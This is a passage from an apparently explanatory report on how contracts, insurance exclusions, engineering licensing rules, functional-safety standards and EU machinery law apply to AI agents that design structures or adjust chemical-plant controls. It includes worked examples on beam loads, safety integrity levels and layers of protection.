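The vendor has one way to resist, because the indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the agreement. The vendor would presumably argue that supplying a defective model was such a violation, and Anthropic would deny it.

The indemnity in the 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement is broader. The vendor must cover claims related to any application it has built on the model, even if nobody broke a rule, so it may have to pay even when an operator approved the action. Skipping the review still makes the vendor's position worse, because a vendor that breaks the usage rules loses its protection against claims for indirect losses, and OpenAI could then also try to recover its own lost profits.

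Developers promise much less in return. Both companies agree to defend customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, but neither company's terms include a similar promise for injuries or damaged equipment.

### What insurers have stopped covering

A plant that cannot recover a loss from its suppliers may be able to claim on its insurance. General liability insurance pays when a policyholder is legally responsible for injuring someone or damaging their property, so it would normally cover the neighbour's claim against the plant. Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans usually call errors and omissions cover, pays when a client suffers a loss through a mistake in professional work, such as an integrator's faulty configuration. The plant needs property and business interruption insurance to cover damage to its own reactor and lost production.

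Until recently most of these policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid for losses it caused because the wording did not exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). For example, technology errors and omissions policies could cover software failures whether or not AI was involved, according to the law firm Fenwick.

Insurers worry most that AI can repeat an error very quickly. Lyons describes a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leaving the insurer with thousands of identical claims at once instead of one. Reactor agents could create the same problem if a hundred plants used the same version of a model and it misread a particular kind of fault.

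In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. A plant whose policy contains it could lose cover for the neighbour's claim. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work, so it matters more to vendors and integrators. The narrowest, CG 40 48, set out in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so it would not affect cover for bodily injury or property damage from an explosion.

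According to *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a note for construction companies by the law firm Cohen Seglias, the forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". An agent built on a language model clearly fits this definition. A smaller learned controller that only adjusts a building's ventilation is harder to classify, because its owner could argue that it creates no content and the insurer that a new fan speed is a response.

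Human approval may not help much to preserve coverage, because the exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that American courts often read broadly. If an operator approves the agent's proposal to increase a reactor's feed and the reactor bursts, the insurer can argue that the injury still arose out of the proposal. The plant's owner would answer that it arose out of the operator's decision.

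W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went further in 2025 with what it calls an absolute exclusion for directors' and officers', fiduciary, and errors and omissions policies. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from an American insurance agents' association. An integrator with this exclusion in its professional policy could have no cover for most claims about a reactor agent, whether or not the agent was advisory.

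Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain the ISO exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes. She had seen more insurers ask state regulators to approve the forms, and expected most kinds of policy to have some AI exclusion soon. She thought some insurers would forgo exclusions to keep customers, or would cover AI for a higher premium. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the forms but did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

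George Lewin-Smith made a much bolder forecast before the forms took effect, predicting that 95 per cent of insurers would use them immediately. He had a commercial interest in that outcome, as a co-founder of Testudo, a company set up to sell the cover that the exclusions remove.

### Who sells cover for AI errors

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a policy that Testudo planned to launch at the end of 2025 through Lloyd's, the London insurance market. It would cover bodily injury and property damage caused by relying on AI output or interacting with it, as well as financial loss to others. That could suit a plant that buys a finished agent. Testudo did not plan to insure developers, or vendors that adapt a general model for a particular use, so the company that built the reactor agent would need another insurer. The reinsurer Munich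 Re and Armilla, another firm that arranges cover through Lloyd's, have also introduced insurance for generative AI.

*AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that can see what an agent does could charge less when an operator confirms each action, or refuse to cover an agent that acts alone. The ISO exclusions don't distinguish between these cases, so for now the developers' usage policies are a clearer reason than these insurance forms to keep an operator in charge of the feed valve.

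### The neighbour's claim

The caps and disclaimers do not limit the claim of a neighbour who signed none of these contracts, or remove any duty of care that an engineer owes to the public. An exclusion in the plant's insurance policy does not cancel the plant's liability, but may leave the plant to pay from its own funds.

If a small vendor has few assets and no insurance for AI, the neighbour could win €1 million against it and collect very little. In Europe the neighbour could then pursue the model's developer, if the model was also defective. The vendor would still owe the developer an uncapped indemnity but could not pay it. A developer that sells to many small vendors therefore has good reason to insist on human review or independent safety limits, even when its contracts make someone else responsible for the loss.

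## The engineer's seal and the building permit

A chemical company can negotiate with its suppliers over who reviews an agent's output, but it cannot waive a licensing law by contract. Where an American state reserves a design for a licensed engineer, that engineer must sign the final drawings and mark them with a seal, usually a stamp or a digital image. The seal's main legal meaning is that the engineer did or supervised the work, not that the design is sound. This complicates any plan to have an agent design something and an engineer approve the result.

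### What the seal certifies

Each American state and territory licenses its own engineers. The licensing boards are members of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which publishes model texts that legislatures and boards can adopt or alter. Under NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), engineering includes the design of buildings, machines, processes and systems that may affect public health, safety or welfare. Designing a reactor's interlocks fits that description, and choosing an agent's operating envelope probably does too. Changing a feed setpoint looks more like running the plant than designing it, so the seal matters more to the people who set the agent's limits than to the operator who confirms its proposals.

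NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) require an engineer to sign, date and seal every final drawing, specification, report and calculation that goes to a client or a public agency. The signature and seal certify that the engineer did the work or was in responsible charge of it, which the Model Law defines as "direct control and personal supervision". Drafts need no seal if they carry a warning in large bold letters that they are preliminary and not for construction. An agent can therefore produce any number of drafts with this warning, and the sealing rule applies only when one becomes final.

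The Model Rules set four conditions for responsible charge, and the engineer must document that the work met all of them. The client must bring the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm. The engineer must supervise the preparation of the documents and have input before they are complete. The engineer must review the final version, and must have the authority to change it and use that authority where necessary.

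Someone who first sees a design when it is finished can review and correct it, but can no longer supervise its preparation. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds in a position statement that the engineer takes part "from conception to completion", and that reviewing documents afterwards without having been involved in the design does not count as responsible charge.

Suppose a property developer has an agent design an apartment block over a weekend, then pays an engineer on Monday to check and seal the drawings. Under the Model Rules, the seal would be improper even if the engineer checked every sheet and found nothing wrong. By contrast, a person can meet OpenAI's requirement of human review at the very end.

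Some states leave more room for a late review. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge*, the engineer "makes or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions. A Utah statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets an engineer seal some work that other people prepared, after a thorough review and any necessary corrections. The Monday engineer might have a better case in these states. But these provisions were written for work by other people, and it isn't clear how a board would apply them to an agent's work.

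The Model Rules also let a successor engineer take over in a few situations, such as when the original engineer is unavailable or somebody wants to adapt a standard design to a new site. The successor has to perform all the professional services again and build a complete design file, with calculations and research into the building code. The successor can reuse only non-professional work, such as drafting, and bears the burden of proving that the rest was redone. An agent's weekend design fits these situations poorly unless it adapts a standard plan. Still, the rule suggests that a board expects an engineer who arrives late to do much more than read through the design.

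A seal is also easy to misuse. In January 2026 Oklahoma's licensing board held a hearing about plans that carried the seal of an engineer who had left the firm in 2023. According to the State of Oklahoma, he had neither prepared nor approved them. That case did not involve AI, but NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) describes a wider problem with forged seals and with online brokers who sell "sealed" work, some of it fraudulent. The 2023 definition of a seal is only "a symbol, image, or list of information", and an NCEES committee proposed to define it as a representation that the engineer is in responsible control of the document.

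The Model Rules require a digital signature to be under the sole control of the engineer, so an engineer who gave an agent the means to sign would break them. The signature must also become invalid if any data in the document changes. If an agent moves a bolt hole after the engineer has signed, somebody has to describe and date the revision, and the engineer in responsible charge of the revision has to sign again.

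### Engineer A's report and drawings

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on engineers' conduct. Its Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an experienced environmental engineer called Engineer A. A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant, as well as plans and specifications for changes to groundwater equipment at a site Engineer A had been observing for more than a year. Engineer A was technically strong but not a confident writer, and the mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had just retired.

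Engineer A used AI for both jobs, including a newly released drafting tool that Engineer A had never used. For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information into the software and refined the prompts to get a draft. Engineer A then checked the key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrases, adjusted some wording and sent the client a sealed draft. Engineer A gave the design documents only a cursory review and made some changes to suit the site.

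The client thought the report was satisfactory, except that it read as though two people had written it. The client, not the engineer, noticed that the drawings had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The ethics board first concluded that using AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, but had uploaded the client's private information to an open AI tool without permission and had not documented the necessary technical citations.

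The board had to decide whether a high-level review of the drawings was enough. It held that using the drafting tool was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the documents.

Finally, the board considered whether Engineer A should have told the client about the AI. It found no professional or ethical duty to do so unless the contract required it, though it favoured openness when AI plays a substantial role. Its reasoning is slightly inconsistent, because it also said in its discussion that the AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work.

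The board accepted a report first drafted by software, which matters more for AI agents. It did so even though NSPE's definition of responsible charge seems to require the engineer's involvement throughout. Engineer A had known the site for a year, assembled the information and directed the drafting, and the board compared this with checking an intern's draft. In the board's view, an engineer should give an AI tool guidelines and constraints, as with an intern, then question its output and accept it only after understanding it. The engineer can therefore leave the drafting to an agent, but has to be involved when the agent gets its instructions.

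The board had reached similar conclusions about older technology. In 1990 it allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided design software, provided the work was under their direction and control. In 1998 it considered a CD-ROM advertised as letting someone who had never designed a highway do so by pointing and clicking. An engineer bought it and began offering design services in a field where he or she had no experience, which the board found unethical. The software was presumably far worse than a current AI agent, but the board objected to the engineer's lack of competence, which better software does not remove.

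### What the licensing boards ask for

A state board can take away an engineer's licence, which an ethics opinion cannot do. On 16 July 2025, North Carolina's board approved one of the more demanding American texts on AI. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require an engineer to keep direct control of work that involves AI, oversee all the data that goes in, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

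Under the guidelines, engineers should review the work in progress as well as the final product, with the authority to change or reject either. They should know the project's scope and limits well enough to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and may give the AI only data they have verified as accurate and complete. They should not use AI on projects where they lack established competence.

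Much of the text is about record-keeping. The engineer should keep the calculations and drawings, the AI tool's input and output data, the processing methods, any assessments of the tool, and the procedures used to validate its results. These records have to support the engineer's claim of responsible charge. Without them, an engineer who supervised an agent closely would have trouble proving it to a board.

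The requirement to be able to reproduce the output is the hardest to interpret. An agent might compare ten thousand floor layouts and choose the cheapest. No engineer could repeat that search by hand, but the engineer could calculate the loads on the chosen layout and confirm that it meets the code. The rule is demanding but workable if the board wants only that check, but it rules out much of what makes an agent useful if the board wants the engineer to repeat the search. Under the guidelines, engineers should be able to reproduce results "if necessary", which suggests that checking the chosen layout is enough.

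Until 1 May 2024, an engineer in North Carolina could exercise responsible charge only over an employee, according to NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*. That restriction would have suited AI agents badly, because they are not employees. The amended rule drops the word "employee", but it still bans engineers from sealing work they did not directly control and personally supervise, as the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) explained.

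At the national level, NCEES adopted a position statement on AI in 2025, asking engineers to check AI output independently before implementing it and state boards to write their own guidelines or rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to licensees in January 2026 with a covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that the statement is not part of Idaho law or rule. An Idaho engineer who ignores the statement could still be disciplined under the ordinary rules on responsible charge.

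Canadian regulators have gone into more detail about testing. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has adopted as a guideline, suggests that engineers note the make and version of the tool, run test cases through it and record the inputs and outputs. If the AI keeps learning, they may need to validate its output each time they use it. The document also tells engineers not to rely on AI where safety is at risk unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind the output. Taken literally, that would exclude large language models from most structural work, since even their developers only partly understand their internal processes.

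A newer guideline from Newfoundland and Labrador, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), approved in May, addresses this problem more directly. It acknowledges that fully verifying a tool built on a language model may be impractical. To compensate, it calls for more human review, along with evidence that the vendor is reputable and the tool suits the task. The guideline covers monitoring and control systems as well as designs, so it would apply to an engineer who configures an agent for a chemical plant.

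PEGNL also differs from NSPE's ethics board in requiring its members to tell clients, regulators or other stakeholders when AI materially influences a deliverable. Engineers who ignore the guideline can be disciplined, and they cannot offer the software's mistake as a defence. California's Assembly Bill 316 bars a similar defence in court, although defendants can still blame another person, usually the engineer who sealed the drawing.

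Europe has no equivalent of the NCEES model because the licensing of engineers varies by country. Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, has instead issued an *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*. In it, Cortis, Edman and colleagues (2026) write that many European countries give engineers authority to sign off work, and that an engineer cannot delegate this responsibility to a tool. They grade the checks by risk. Tidying text needs a basic review, while drafting a technical summary needs a competent engineer to compare it with known data or calculations. Anything that influences a design decision or a formal sign-off needs verification, traceable sources and an independent review.

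### Sealing a beam that an agent designed

Suppose an agent designs a steel beam for the floor of a plant's control building, along with the bolted connections at its ends. The beam spans 8 metres and carries an even load of 20 kilonewtons per metre, after the safety factors in the building code. If the ends are free to rotate slightly, the largest bending moment, which measures how hard the load bends the beam, is at mid-span:

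M = wL²/8 = 20 × 8² / 8 = 160 kilonewton-metres

Each end carries half the load, or 80 kilonewtons. The agent picks a beam that can resist 185 kilonewton-metres and connections that can each carry 90 kilonewtons. Both pass, and the arithmetic is right.

The agent's calculation omits a ventilation unit that will hang from the middle of the beam. The unit appears on the mechanical engineer's drawings, which nobody uploaded. With safety factors, it adds a load of 40 kilonewtons at mid-span. This raises the bending moment by 80 kilonewton-metres (PL/4 for a central load P on a span L), to 240, and the force at each end by 20 kilonewtons, to 100. The beam is therefore overloaded by about 30 per cent and the connections by about 11 per cent.

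An engineer who only repeated the agent's sum would get 160 again and seal an unsafe beam. To be in responsible charge, the engineer has to know what the floor is for, what will stand on it or hang from it, and which edition of the building code applies. The engineer should settle these points before the agent starts and include them in its instructions. North Carolina's rule on verified input data would have required the engineer to look for missing loads at that stage.

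The engineer also has to know how the parts work together. The agent's calculation assumed that the beam's ends could rotate. If the agent's drawing shows them welded rigidly to the columns, the columns will have to resist bending that nobody designed them for. A concrete floor can stop the top of the beam from buckling sideways, but only once the concrete has set, so the beam may need temporary bracing until then.

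Once the engineer has the right loads, they should redo the main calculations without the agent. For one beam, calculating the bending moment and end loads on paper takes a few minutes. Checking sag, buckling and the connections takes longer. A connection can fail at its bolts, plates or welds, or by tearing the steel around the bolts, so checking the bolts' total capacity isn't enough. The engineer then compares the results with the agent's and finds the reason for any difference.

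Before sealing the drawing, the engineer should file the load plan, the code edition, the agent's version, its instructions and all its output. The file should also include the hand calculations and a note of each change the engineer made, with the reason for it. Here, the note would record that the engineer added the ventilation unit and chose a heavier beam. That entry would be better evidence of responsible charge than a signature on every page, because it shows that the engineer made an engineering decision.

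A large building may have several hundred beams, and redoing the calculations for each one by hand would take up most of the time the agent saves. The British Columbia advisory lets engineers validate ordinary design software periodically against a textbook problem or a hand calculation and log the results. To avoid redoing every beam, a firm could have the agent prepare the inputs and a conventional program, validated this way, do the calculations. The engineer could then concentrate on the loads, the assumptions and the unusual beams. But a board would not be satisfied if the engineer never looked at the inputs, where the error was in this example.

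NCSEA, the American structural engineers' council, advises engineers to validate output from AI, just as they would output from interns or other software. It also recommends that firms keep up mentoring and manual calculation. Any rule that an engineer must be able to reproduce the work without AI depends on firms following this second recommendation, since an engineer who has never sized a beam by hand cannot check one that way.

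### Engineers who need no licence

Many engineers in American manufacturing never seal anything, because the industrial exemption in many states lets a company's own employees engineer its products or equipment without a licence. The exemption's scope varies by state, so an employee of a chemical company with plants in several states may need a licence in one state but not in another.

The NCEES Model Law contains no such exemption. It lets unlicensed employees do engineering work only if a licensed engineer has responsible charge of it and verifies it, and they may not make the final design decisions. A company that engineers only for itself or for its parent or subsidiary does not need a certificate of authorization, the licence for an engineering firm. In a state that followed the model exactly, the chemical company could run its own engineering department without a certificate, but a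 licensed engineer would still have to be in charge of the work.

In a state with a broad exemption, the company's engineers could set an agent's operating envelope without anyone's seal. An outside consultant doing the same job would generally need a licence. The exemption usually gives little protection to a vendor that configures its agent for somebody else's plant, though vendors may argue that they are selling software rather than engineering services.

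Exempt companies have other controls in place of the seal. A plant with hazardous chemicals normally has a management-of-change procedure, a formal review required before any change to equipment, procedures or control logic. Connecting an agent to the feed controller would require this review. The company also answers for accidents under the liability rules, and certifiers may have to examine the safety equipment. These controls apply to the company or the equipment, whereas a seal puts one engineer's right to practise at stake. An exempt company therefore has more freedom to decide that an agent's work needs no individual approval.

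NSPE would like to narrow that freedom. Its position on AI is that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would cover the vendor's programmers as well as the plant's staff. Engineers Canada's *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science* (2026) makes the narrower claim that engineers who develop or use such tools for engineering work are subject to their regulators' oversight. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work and status if its proposal became law, but the gap it points to is real, since a state may require a licensed engineer for the beam above a control room but not for the software that runs the reactor next door.

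### Who approves the plans

Even after an engineer seals the plans, the owner usually needs a building permit from a building official before construction can start. The official works for the city, county or other local authority and has legal power to approve or refuse the plans. The official checks that the plans comply with the building code, but the engineer remains responsible for the design and cannot use the official's approval as a defense if a beam fails.

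Structural engineers already use AI tools to search building codes, according to NCSEA, so an applicant can check the plans for violations before submitting them. A building department can use similar software to flag problems in the drawings, such as a corridor that is too narrow or a missing fire rating. The software is then advisory, like the reactor agent, and an official still decides whether to issue the permit.

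Standard home solar installations are an exception, because some American local authorities let software issue the permit. The installer enters the details of the house and equipment, the software compares them with fixed rules, and a design that passes gets its permit without an official reading the plans. Unusual designs go to a person for ordinary review. An inspector normally visits the finished installation.

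The officials in these places still exercised their authority, but earlier, when they accepted the rules that the software applies, much as a plant's engineers do when they set an operating envelope. The approach suits rooftop solar because the systems are very similar and built from tested products, and the main requirements fit on a checklist. It doesn't need a learned model. A chemical plant's control building can be unusual in far more ways, and the fact that makes it unusual may be missing from the file, as in the case of the ventilation unit.

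### Whether the engineer's check is worth the cost

A client could object that the rules fail either way. If the engineer redoes everything, the agent saves very little. If the engineer skims the output, the client pays for the signature of someone who will catch few errors, as with Engineer A's drawings. The objection is plausible to anyone who has approved a long document while tired, though how well people catch an AI system's mistakes is a separate question with its own evidence.

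The profession's reply is that the rules have always required more than skimming. In the case of Engineer A's drawings, NSPE's ethics board found that the engineer had not reviewed the drawings properly, and that AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's. An engineer who sets the constraints, supplies the loads and questions the first results can prevent mistakes that a final check would miss. Cortis and colleagues would also limit the burden of review by reserving the most thorough checks for work that affects safety or formal approval.

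This is a good answer for the control-building beam, where the engineer helped most before the agent had calculated anything. It is weaker for work that hardly varies. If an agent has designed the same warehouse frame five hundred times and a validated program has checked each one, an engineer who supervises the next from conception to completion may add little except someone to hold responsible. Regulators value that accountability for its own sake. According to Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* (2024), the American architects' boards said regulators should not limit technology that helps the profession protect the public, but insisted that a licensed person stay accountable for everything under the seal. A client who wants cheaper warehouses may reasonably ask whether one engineer could be accountable for the standard design and its limits,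 instead of for every copy. The Model Rules do not allow that yet, since an engineer must take charge of a standard plan again even to adapt it to a new site.

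## Certifying a safety function

A client who wants one approval to cover every copy of a standard warehouse design is asking for the treatment that safety equipment already gets. Once a certifier has examined a reactor's automatic trip and engineers have installed it, the trip shuts the feed valve whenever the reactor gets too hot, without anyone's approval. An agent could in principle be certified to act in the same way, but a certifier would want evidence of how rarely it fails, and that is very hard to get for a large language model.

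### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly when something goes wrong. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. Neither is a law, but regulators tend to treat them as good practice, so a plant that ignored them would have to explain why after an accident.

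Engineers start with a hazard, a possible source of harm, such as a reaction that makes heat faster than the coolant can remove it. They define a safety function, an action that brings the equipment to a safe state when the hazard arises. For this reaction, it might be to close the feed valve within 30 seconds if the temperature passes 110°C. The function needs a sensor, some logic and a valve, and it fails if any of them fails.

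A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how rarely a safety function may fail. For a trip that the plant needs at most once a year, the grade depends on the chance that the trip fails when needed. For a function that is needed more often or runs all the time, it depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Chance of failure when called on | Dangerous failures per hour |
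|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

A trip valve can seize without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. Suppose such hidden failures happen at a rate of λ per hour and staff test the valve every T hours. A failure stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the chance that the valve is out of order at any given moment is about λT/2. With one failure per million hours and a yearly test, that is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or 0.0044. If the sensor adds 0.0013 and the logic 0.0001, the whole function fails about 6 out of every 1,000 times it is needed, which is within the SIL 2 range.

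Engineers can take the valve's failure rate from records of many similar valves. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 treats its faults as design mistakes and calls for a clear specification, disciplined programming, reviews and tests, with stricter demands at higher SILs. This suits a trip, whose logic may be a few lines that a reviewer can check against the specification, but nobody can check the billions of numbers inside a language model that way. The 2010 edition of the standard lists fault correction by artificial intelligence as a software technique and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

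### How long a test would take

If a certifier can't read the model, the obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count the failures. Suppose a component fails dangerously at random, at a rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in t hours is e^(−rt). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r, the clean run has to be long enough that a component failing at rate r would have only a 5 per cent chance of managing it:

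e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

For a function in continuous use, SIL 3 requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The test therefore needs about 3 × 10⁷ hours without a dangerous failure, which would take one unit some 3,400 years. A thousand identical units could accumulate those hours in about three and a half years. One dangerous failure during the test would increase the hours required by nearly 60 per cent.

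A function that the plant rarely needs requires less testing. By similar arithmetic, showing that it fails less than once in 100 emergencies takes about 300 emergencies without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000. No real reactor will have 3,000 cooling failures, but a simulator can produce that many. At the 52 seconds per run that Vyas and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1-mini, 3,000 runs would take less than two days.

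That model found an acceptable setting in 28 of 30 runs. At 95 per cent confidence, its true failure rate could still be almost one in five. Even 30 successes in 30 runs would have shown only that the rate was below about one in ten, the highest rate SIL 1 allows. A more capable model would fail less often, but proving that would take just as many clean runs. The runs are also valid evidence only if the simulated faults resemble the real ones in kind and frequency.

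Failure-free hours count as evidence only for the model version that ran them, so the count restarts when the model changes. If a supplier replaces its model every three months, each version would have to collect its own 30 million hours in that time, which would take about 13,700 reactors running it at the same time.

Because the new version is similar to the old one, some of the evidence about ordinary performance probably carries over. But the certifier also needs evidence about failures so rare that nobody may have seen one, and an update that improves the average answer can add such a failure without anyone noticing. The plant could freeze the version, as Vyas and colleagues recommend, but it would then give up the improvements and depend on the supplier to keep an old model running.

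### Counting the operator twice

A plant's safety can come from several barriers rather than one device. In layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then multiply that frequency by the chance that each barrier fails to stop it.

Suppose a wrong feed setpoint reaches the reactor's controller 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. A high-temperature alarm then calls the operator, who fails to stop the feed 1 time in 10, the usual planning figure. The relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The vessel should therefore burst with a frequency of

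0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ a year

or once in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the barriers are independent, meaning that whatever started the trouble, or defeated one barrier, does not also weaken the next.

Now suppose that an advisory agent proposed the setpoint and the same operator approved it. When the alarm sounds a few minutes later, that operator has to judge whether the reactor is in trouble, using the same screen and the same readings. Having just accepted the agent's explanation, the operator may well dismiss the alarm. A careful analyst would stop counting the operator's response as a barrier, which leaves 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ a year, or one burst vessel in 1,000 years.

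The extra check makes the plant's calculated risk ten times worse because the example kept the frequency of wrong setpoints at 0.1 a year, although the operator's approval should stop some of them. If the agent proposes a wrong setpoint once in ten years and the plant can show that its operators reject nine out of ten such proposals, the result is 10⁻⁴ again. The plant can count the operator as a check on the agent or as the response to the alarm, but not as both, which would wrongly give 10⁻⁵. A more generous analyst might give partial credit for the alarm response. If an operator who has approved a wrong setpoint then misses the alarm half the time, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 5 × 10⁻⁵.

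The difference affects what the plant has to buy. If the company's target is 10⁻⁵ a year, a plant at 10⁻⁴ needs a trip that fails no more than 1 time in 10. A plant at 10⁻³ needs one that fails no more than 1 time in 100, which is the boundary of SIL 2 and may require a second sensor or more frequent tests. It might be cheaper to send the alarm to someone who had no part in the approval.

IEC 61511 also bars a plant from assuming that an ordinary control system, meaning one not built to the standard, fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about 0.09 times a year. The plant can claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from any single layer of ordinary control, the same limit that applies to alarms. If an ordinary control system caused the problem, the plant can count only one other layer of ordinary control as protection, and that layer must be separate from the part that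 failed.

An agent that adjusts setpoints belongs with the ordinary controls. Unless it had been built to the safety standard, analysts would therefore assume that it upsets the reactor about once in 11 years, even if it were far more reliable. This is frustrating for the supplier of such an agent, but the supplier would face the 3/r problem in trying to prove a lower failure rate.

### Standards for learned components

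IEC 61508 was written for hardware and conventional programs, so the standards bodies have been working on a supplement. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three uses of AI. AI can work inside a safety function, as when a camera system decides that a person is too close to a saw. It can control equipment while conventional safety functions keep it safe. Engineers can also use AI to design and develop a safety function.

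The last of these may be the easiest for an agent. An agent that writes the logic for a trip produces ordinary code, which a certifier can read and test as if a person had written it. The agent does not run when the reactor overheats, so its failure rate isn't part of the calculation, but its mistakes can still end up in the code.

The report sorts AI inside the safety function into three groups by how well engineers can justify it. The first group is simple learned components that existing safety standards cover. For the second, engineers can identify the properties that matter, such as robustness to unfamiliar input, and find methods to achieve them. For the third, they cannot yet do this. A large language model that plans its own steps seems to belong in the third group, at least for a function with a demanding SIL.

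TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and sets no requirements that a product could meet or fail. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, should go further. According to BSI, the British standards body, the guidance part keeps the same scope and adds general considerations about how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

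In *Agent Manufacturing*, Zhang (2026) calls the verification of factory agents an open research problem, unlike the deterministic validation that IEC 61508 offers for conventional automation. Zhang also cites a survey of such agents in industry that found evidence of real deployment for only 9.1 per cent of the systems it covered.

### Machines that learn under European law

EU law requires an outside examiner for some safety functions. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers most assemblies with a drive system and at least one moving part, such as robots, presses and forklift trucks. Cars and most other road vehicles fall under their own rules. The regulation counts software as a safety component if it is sold separately to fulfil a safety function and its failure would endanger people. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027.

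Annex I of the regulation lists the riskier kinds of machinery. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes two entries about AI. One covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the other covers machines with such systems built in. Both are in Part A, and a third party must assess products in that part, according to a European Parliament summary. Makers of Part B products can assess their own products if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting its rules.

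Products with serious risks belong in Part A when, for example, no harmonised standards cover them or the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are uncertain. Both currently seem true of learned safety components. The European Commission can move a category to Part B as knowledge improves, so the requirement for outside examination may not be permanent.

The scope of the term "self-evolving" is unclear. It plainly covers a component that keeps learning in the customer's factory, but it may not cover a network that is trained to recognise people near a saw and frozen before sale, or an agent that changes only when its supplier replaces the model. According to IBF Solutions, four manufacturers' associations complained that the meaning was unsettled and asked for a delay of at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed them, and by March 2026 the associations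 had dropped the request without giving a reason.

The regulation also requires the control system of a self-evolving machine to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, record data about its safety decisions, and allow people to correct the machine at any time.

A plant that adds an agent to a machine it already owns should check whether this is a "substantial modification", which is defined differently here than in the product liability rules. A change qualifies if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain further protection, such as a protective device that can't be added without altering the existing safety control system. Adding an agent together with a new safety device to contain it could easily meet all three conditions. The plant would then take on the manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, including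 any third-party assessment.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act originally added a second set of requirements to these. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, logging, accuracy and human oversight.

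In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. They apply to products under the laws in Section B only when the EU writes them into the law for that sector.

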